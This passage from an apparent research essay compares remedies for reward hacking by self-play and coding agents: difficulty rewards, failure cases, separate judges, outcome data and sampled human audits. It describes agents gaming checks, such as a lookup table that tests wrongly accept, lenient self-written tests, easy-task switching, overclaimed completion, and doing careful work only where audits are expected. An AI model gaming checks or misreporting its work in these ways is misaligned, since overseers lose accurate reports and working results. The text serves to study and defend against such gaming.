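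*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the two problems separately. For the second, it develops Bill Hibbard's proposal to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. Suppose a robot earns reward for diamonds in a goal area and can tape a picture of a diamond over its camera lens. Doing so would increase a reward computed from the camera image but not one computed from the robot's beliefs, because the robot knows it taped the picture there.

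This works only if the agent's beliefs track the task, the reward function reads those beliefs correctly, and the agent has no incentive to change the model that produces them. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the approach needs an accurate world model, but argues that an agent without one would fail in much simpler and more serious ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

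For a coding agent, the proposal would mean scoring whether the model represents the work as finished, not whether it says so in its closing message. That would help against overclaims if someone could read the model's belief reliably. It would not help with bugs the agent missed, because the agent would believe the code works.

The reply also doesn't address ordinary gaming, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues explicitly exclude from their definition of tampering. Codex's lookup table, for example, was a program that the tests wrongly accepted. It changed neither the tests nor the information they received.

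The argument from present goals also doesn't fully apply to current systems, because it concerns an agent that plans ahead and chooses whether to deceive itself. Training involves no such choice, so a model can learn habits that get incomplete work past its own check even if it doesn't plan to.

### Which route each remedy closes

No remedy closes every route, as the following comparison shows.

| Remedy | Easier or vaguer tasks | A more lenient check | Errors in a fixed check |
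| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for middling difficulty | Discourages easy tasks, but not vague ones | Stops checks that accept everything | No protection |
| Failure cases | No protection against easy tasks | Removes tests that accept the listed mistakes | Covers only the listed mistakes |
| Separate judge | Helps only if it also reviews the tasks | Helps if the agent can't set the judge's standard | Catches errors that the judge can see |
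| Outcome data | Gives no credit for tasks that don't affect the outcome | Replaces the agent's check | Moves the problem to the outcome measure |
| Sampled human audits | Helps only if people also review the tasks | Reveals leniency | Finds common errors and can help correct them |

In self-play training, a reward for medium difficulty reverses much of the worked example. Under R-Zero's proposer reward, before the penalty for repetition, the hard task (a = 0.26) earns 0.52, the easy one (a = 0.86) earns 0.28, and a task whose check accepts everything earns nothing. But an impossible task earns the full reward if the check accepts half of the failed attempts at random. Because a noisy check can earn the same reward as a suitably difficult task, this reward works best with a check that rarely makes mistakes, such as running a program.

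The benefit for learning is also uncertain. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a reward that peaks at a 50% success rate lowered final accuracy by 2%. The paper attributes R-Zero's gains to other parts of the system. It didn't test whether the reward reduces gaming.

A proposer can also game its own reward. In *G-Zero* (2026), the proposer writes a question and a hint, and its reward is higher when the hint has a larger effect on the other model's response. A long hint could have a large effect without being useful, so *G-Zero* penalises hints above a certain length. It also penalises questions that repeat each other's wording. *CompassPlay* (2026) notes that some systems multiply the difficulty reward by a judge's score. This could discourage pointless tasks, but it brings a judge back into a loop that otherwise relies on a program or proof checker.

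Failure cases guard against a different form of gaming, the overly lenient test. They removed such tests in the Self-Challenging experiments, but they don't limit how trivial a task may be. They are also hard to write for a vague task, since it isn't clear what would count as failing it. That difficulty could be useful, because a harness can discard any task for which the proposer can't supply a convincing failure.

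A separate judge helps most when the work itself contains clear evidence of a problem. Park and Choi cite *EvilGenie*, a study of coding tasks in which a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting reward hacking and hidden tests added little. A judge that opened Codex's compiler would probably notice thousands of saved answers. It would help less in a case like Park and Choi's own experiment, where the files could not show how visitors would respond.

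Asking the agent to look for its own gaming takes fewer resources but is less reliable. In an earlier study, reproduced as an appendix to the SpecBench paper, the same research group had agents optimise code against a public score. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved but a more realistic private score didn't. In some versions, the agent also reviewed its own search history for signs of exploitation, either at random steps or whenever the public score rose significantly.

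| When the agent reviewed its history | Reward hacking, graphics-processor code | Reward hacking, scheduling and packing problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After a significant rise in the public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

The reviews helped with one kind of task at two settings, but the better of those settings raised the rate by about 20 points on the other kind. There is no obvious reason why 15% should work when 10% and 20% don't, so chance may explain some of the pattern. The search also still selected programs by their public score, so the reviews left the incentive in place.

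Outcome data can prevent several kinds of gaming at once. If a website owner counts only signups, the agent gains nothing by setting itself an easy analysis task or by writing a lenient check for it. In the web service that prompted Park and Choi's experiment, a separate process read the database and web analytics. If it found no real progress, it left a rejection notice that the agent had to read at the start of the next cycle. Park and Choi didn't test this notice separately from the rest of the system.

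An outcome measure can still be wrong, since a signup count includes worthless signups. Outcomes can also take weeks to appear, and they are available only when a person has decided what the work is for. An agent exploring a game out of curiosity has no equivalent of a signup count, so outcome data works better for agents that choose their own steps towards a fixed aim than for agents that choose their aims.

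Sampled audits work for a wider range of tasks, because a person can examine a result that no program can score. They also supply information that the training log lacks. Moya and colleagues show that the log can't reveal accepted errors, and they prove that no correction based only on the log can guarantee fewer of them without sacrificing right answers. If the right and wrong accepted answers were swapped, the log would look the same, but an update that had helped would do harm. An audit can rule out one of these two cases.

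A small random sample is enough to detect false completions when they are common. If 10% of accepted tasks are false completions, checking 29 tasks gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are, the same chance requires checking about 300. Random selection matters because an agent that could predict which tasks people would inspect might do careful work only on those.

Correcting the errors takes more than finding one. Moya and colleagues prove a guarantee for their audit-based correction, but it assumes that the audited answers include every wrong answer the model is producing. In their experiment, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers worked almost as well as auditing all of them, but the answers were strings of digits with a known solution. People auditing a website or a long program will miss some faults, and they may overlook others because of a confident report.

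The kinds of gaming auditors prevent also depend on what they are asked to judge. If they check only whether each accepted task is complete, the agent that switched to easy tasks will pass with 99% precision. They also need to see which tasks the agent proposed, abandoned and left out, and to judge whether the completed ones were worth setting.
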